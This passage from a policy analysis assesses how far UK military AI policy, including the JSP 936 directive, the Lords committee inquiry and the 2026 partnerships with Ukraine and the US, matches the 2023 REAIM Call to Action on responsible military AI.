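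The Dutch government was in a similar position but responded more actively. In a June 2023 letter in the Tweede Kamer papers, Dutch ministers noted that their defence ministry already had a data science and AI strategy. They promised more work on the ministry's policy for algorithms, said they would keep encouraging other countries to write strategies, and promised to pay for regional training of government officials "on the basis of" the Call. The British documents found do not link new work or money to the Call in this way.

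For the UK, paragraph 19 was more useful as a request to other countries. In its strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence had already pointed to its own published approach and urged other countries to publish theirs, arguing that public declarations help understanding, scrutiny and dialogue. In The Hague, more than 50 governments, including China's, endorsed a similar invitation.

### Did endorsing it change anything?

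The simplest view is that the endorsement changed nothing, because British policy already met the Call's terms. The strategy predates the Call, and most of the table supports this view. A March 2023 Just Security article described the Call as "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures" and counted the UK among the states that already had national policies on military AI. British officials' later silence about the Call also supports this view.

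This view is mostly right about domestic policy, but it overlooks a few gaps in the strategy. Besides data and over-reliance, one gap concerns international exchange. Endorsers agreed in paragraph 15 of the Call that all states, "especially developing countries", should benefit from such exchange. The strategy concentrates on allies and partners and has no similar passage, so acting on the Call would have required some further work.

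The endorsement may also have been useful for spreading British-style principles abroad. There is good evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wanted this. In Ambitious, Safe, Responsible, the MOD wrote that the principles would "form the core of the UK’s approach to creating agreed norms" internationally. The British delegation built its workshop in The Hague around them. Two months later, MOD minutes recorded that the principles went further than NATO's.

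There is much less evidence that it worked. No source found shows a country adopting British-style principles because of the Call, and paragraph 19 leaves each state free to write its own. The Call also falls short of the strategy's aims. It refers several times to international security and stability but never to democratic values, a mention of which might have put China off. The MOD had also wanted international systems to be able to "enforce norms and standards effectively", but the Call contains no provision for this.

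Some of the Call's wording seems to come from British documents. Its preamble, published by the Government of the Netherlands, says AI has "extraordinary potential as an enabling technology" and lets armed forces "make powerful use of previously unimaginable quantities of data". The strategy contains the first phrase with the word "general" added, and Ambitious, Safe, Responsible contains the second word for word.

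The shared phrases do not show that British diplomats shaped the text. Dutch officials could have copied them from documents published online, or both governments could have used an older source. A Dutch ministerial letter of 8 July 2022, also in the Tweede Kamer papers, mentions talks with 17 countries about the summit's political outcome. The 2023 letter says that the Call grew out of consultations with a group of countries from all regions. Neither letter names the countries, and the UK may have been among them. The shared phrases are in the introduction, not in the numbered paragraphs.

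Endorsement could also have given people outside the Ministry of Defence (MOD) a standard to hold it to, since the ministry can rewrite its own policy but not the Call. This may matter because in December 2025 the MOD was considering a refresh of its 2022 approach, though officials saw it as a chance to reaffirm the principles. If a later version weakened human accountability, MPs could quote paragraph 6 of the Call to ministers. However, British policy is stronger than the Call on most points, so the MOD could loosen it considerably before breaching the Call. When panel members discussed the refresh, they suggested NATO's as the international standard to emphasise.

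## Has UK conduct since 2023 matched the Call to Action?

In its written policies, the UK has done most of what the Call to Action asks. Since February 2023 the MOD has written detailed rules on human responsibility, oversight, training and testing, and has published the main ones. It has published very little about how well particular AI systems meet them. No evidence was found that the UK has broken the Call, though the Call's wording is so loose that it would be hard to break. Peers, researchers and campaigners hold the UK to stricter standards, several of which it does not meet.

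### The Lords inquiry

In December 2023 the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*. The committee agreed with the MOD's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that practice had fallen short of it. The MOD had told the committee that transparency and outside challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It also complained that the MOD published no figures for its spending on AI and had no working definition of an autonomous weapon system.

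The UK Government accepted much of this in its February 2024 reply. It agreed that accountability can never pass to a machine, that AI systems need rigorous testing, and that personnel must be properly trained before they operate or command autonomous weapons. Its only qualification on training was that an operator needs less technical knowledge than an engineer. It conceded that it had "more to do" on transparency.

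On other points ministers agreed in principle without doing what the committee asked. Peers wanted thresholds for when a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service would need a new legal review. Ministers replied that a new review "would be appropriate" after a material change, but set no threshold. They said they supported publishing spending figures but could not easily produce them, because AI is usually one component of a larger programme.

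### Why ministers would not define autonomous weapons

Under the committee's proposed definition, a "fully" autonomous weapon system needs nothing more from its operator after someone switches it on, and can find targets, choose among them and use lethal force by itself. A "partially" autonomous system would have some decision-making autonomy in those functions. Peers argued that the UK could not make meaningful policy or engage fully in international talks without a definition.

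Ministers refused to adopt an official definition, mainly because supporters of a ban tend to treat any such definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument. They wrote that this would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They expected adversaries to use such an instrument to hold back legitimate British research while ignoring it themselves. They also objected that the committee's definitions depend on what a system could do, whatever controls its users apply, so a ban based on them could cover a weapon that its operators never allow to act autonomously.

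The technical objection has some force, but it is a reason to write a better definition rather than to have none. In November 2024 the MOD included in its internal rules a working description of an "autonomous system" as one that can decide on a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". The last clause deals with much the same problem that ministers had raised nine months earlier. The MOD can evidently describe autonomy when its engineers need it to, and the tactical reason probably mattered more than the technical one.

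None of this breaches the Call to Action, which does not ask states to define autonomous weapons or negotiate a treaty on them. The most relevant provision is paragraph 14, on helping governments understand one another's policies, which a definition might help to do.

### The UK position on a treaty

In the same reply, ministers called international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" for new weapons. They did not take up the committee's call to agree an international instrument swiftly. But they accept that existing law already rules out some autonomous weapons. In March 2023, a month after the Hague summit, the UK co-sponsored draft articles at the UN expert group that included measures against weapons that by their nature cannot comply with that law. The UK disagrees with supporters of a treaty about whether states need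 new binding rules.

The UK still seems to hold this position. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty, which more than 100 of them wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. This evidence is second-hand and not entirely clear, because the summary also describes European and NATO states as supporting or willing to consider a new protocol.

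Russia led the objections, so British reluctance was not the only reason the talks failed. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, likewise described an agreement to keep talking with no firm commitment.

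### What JSP 936 requires

The MOD's main step since 2023 is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a defence-wide directive on how teams should apply the five ethical principles of 2022. Ministers had promised it for early 2024, and the first part came out that November as the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, described as "among the frontrunners", were already applying it in May 2024, when they briefed the ethics panel on their work, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

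The directive applies to all MOD staff and to every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It covers targeting and surveillance software as well as language models used in personnel departments, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice.

A project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again whenever the project changes materially. The resulting rating determines who can approve the project:

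| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the MOD's requirements and investment committees |
| Severe or critical | The MOD's second permanent secretary or, by exception, ministers |

Teams rate the risk that remains once their controls are in place and working as intended. This makes sense when the controls work, but a team that overestimates its controls will rate the risk too low, and its project may never reach the senior people who could have questioned it.

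Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that proper checks exist across its AI projects. Its executive board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. For every agreed use of a system, someone must set out where humans exercise control and who is ultimately responsible.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' first year, calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They do not test or certify systems. If a system failed, the officer would be accountable for missing or inadequate checks, while the people who owned the risk and the commanders who used the system would be responsible for the system itself.

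JSP 936 is less strict than its frequent use of "must" suggests. Its cover note describes it as, in many ways, "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. An outsider who found that a project did not meet a requirement therefore could not tell from that alone whether anyone had broken the rules.

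### The record on five points

Public evidence shows that the UK has acted on human responsibility. In paragraph 6 of the Call, endorsers promised only to make an effort, and the UK has done so by naming senior officers and requiring a responsible person for each use of AI. Ministers also restated in February 2024 that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons however the UK used AI. No public case has yet shown whether anyone is held to account when a decision made with AI goes wrong.

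The evidence shows that the UK has partly acted on paragraph 12, which covers safeguards and oversight. The approval levels are a real safeguard, and staff must safely halt a system that is causing severe harm. In September 2023 the ethics panel considered a report on how three Ministry of Defence research projects had applied the principles. But two years later the ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". It has not published how many projects its officials have refused, halted or sent back.

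The public also cannot see how teams score ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the MOD's research laboratory, lists the risk assessment toolkit in the second part of JSP 936 as unavailable to the public. Paragraph 12 also mentions human limits of time and capacity. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse how to divide work between people and machines, but it sets no minimum time for a person to review a machine's recommendation.

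The UK has also acted only partly on training, which paragraph 13 covers. JSP 936 fills the 2022 policy's gap on over-reliance by asking training designers to consider how far users should trust a system. But when the directive came out, the MOD had no set competency profile for any AI-specific role. By October 2025 more than half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, which is useful but different from teaching operators where a particular system fails.

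In their statements, the senior officers all named the shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge. The MOD said in 2022 that it would explore licensing military AI operators, and it was still "exploring options" in February 2024. The 2025 report does not mention licensing.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the UK tests military AI systems sufficiently before adopting them. The rules are strict enough. Teams must test a system across its intended conditions, including realistic extreme cases, and show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. But paragraph 8 of the Call is about whether armed forces adopt systems before testing them sufficiently. To judge that, outsiders would need test results, or at least a list of what the MOD tested.

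There are some signs of difficulty. In a June 2026 paper on putting JSP 936 into practice, summarised by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow pointed to a need for better assurance methods. They examined the directive's requirements rather than particular weapons, so their paper does not show that any system entered service too early.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that an AI system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, because the data it receives have changed or an enemy has adapted. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", so each project decides how often to monitor. The UK also has no separate route for buying software or AI, so its purchasing rules still include assumptions made for hardware.

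The UK has clearly acted on paragraph 14, which covers sharing good practice. Other governments can read the first part of JSP 936 and the 2025 report, and the UK has co-hosted a REAIM summit and paid for expert papers. It is a founding member of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 countries, and supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The MOD's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for people who build and supply defence AI. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook indicates how the MOD expects them to design systems and present evidence. However, most of the UK's partners in this work are allies, and the Call was also meant to benefit developing countries.

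### Faster adoption in 2026

The UK is now spending more on the systems these rules are meant to govern. According to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), the government's new Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. That figure does not measure military AI spending as a whole, because it excludes AI used in offices and intelligence work and probably includes ordinary hardware such as airframes and hulls.

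On 24 August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The UK will be able to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and will support Ukraine with research and development in return. The agreement could improve safety as well as speed. The Lords committee had warned that real-world data for training autonomous weapons were scarce and often poor, and a system trained on data from combat should behave more predictably than one trained on simulations.

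But data from one war may cause errors in a system built for another, where the terrain, sensors and civilian presence differ. Under JSP 936, teams must record where data came from, starting at the point of collection, and should show that the data are relevant to the conditions in which the system will operate. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must also be satisfied that foreign data meet British policy. It is not publicly known whether the MOD has made these checks on the Ukrainian data.

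On 22 September Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the US, intended to help the two countries' forces work together, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure. Cole and Wilkinson worry about dependence on the US. British forces already rely on American technology, and people in Westminster have begun to talk about a "kill switch", fearing that the US could turn off systems the UK needs.

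Using American AI also complicates oversight. The senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, as with Ukrainian data, but this is difficult if the supplier will not disclose how a model works or what data it was trained on. In 2025 MOD organisations reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms and for qualified staff to support these checks. The Call to Action does not prohibit such partnerships, and in paragraph 18 its endorsers encourage states to work together.

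### Do safeguards lag behind adoption?

Cole and Wilkinson argue that rapid investment in military AI may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver unless the government adds guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. One of their examples is an American strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the humans overseeing it did not catch the error. Their other examples involve Israeli and Russian systems. These examples are good evidence that human oversight can fail in war, but none of them concerns British conduct.

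The campaign group Action on Armed Violence made a similar case twelve days later. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) warned that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control as the UK adopts military AI faster.

No MOD reply to either article has been found. The closest to one is the 2025 report, in which the MOD concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" in its organisations. That conclusion rests on the organisations' own statements, which the MOD has not published, and it predates the agreements with Ukraine and the US. The staff shortage described in the same report also casts some doubt on it. If the number of AI projects grows faster than the number of people qualified to check them, governance will fall behind even where the rules are sound.

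Much of the criticism concerns things the Call does not ask for:

| What critics want | What the Call asks | UK position |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of autonomous weapons (Lords committee) | Nothing | Refused in February 2024 |
| An international instrument on autonomous weapons (Lords committee) | Nothing | Prefers a non-binding agreement |
| Annual figures for AI spending (Lords committee) | Nothing | Called them very hard to produce in February 2024 |
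| Mandatory testing (Cole and Wilkinson) | Recognition that adoption without "sufficient" testing may cause harm | Compulsory under JSP 936, with exceptions; results unpublished |
| More openness (Cole and Wilkinson, Overton) | Exchange of good practice among states | Publishes policy but little about particular systems |
| Stronger safeguards (Overton) | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | Rules in place, implementation at an early stage |

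Only the demands for testing and stronger safeguards overlap much with the Call. If it turned out that the MOD had put a system into service without adequate testing, or that operators could not realistically overrule it, the UK would be acting against paragraphs 8 and 12. The annual assurance statements contain the evidence most likely to settle the matter. Parliament could ask for a redacted version that includes how many high-risk projects officials had reviewed and how many they had stopped.
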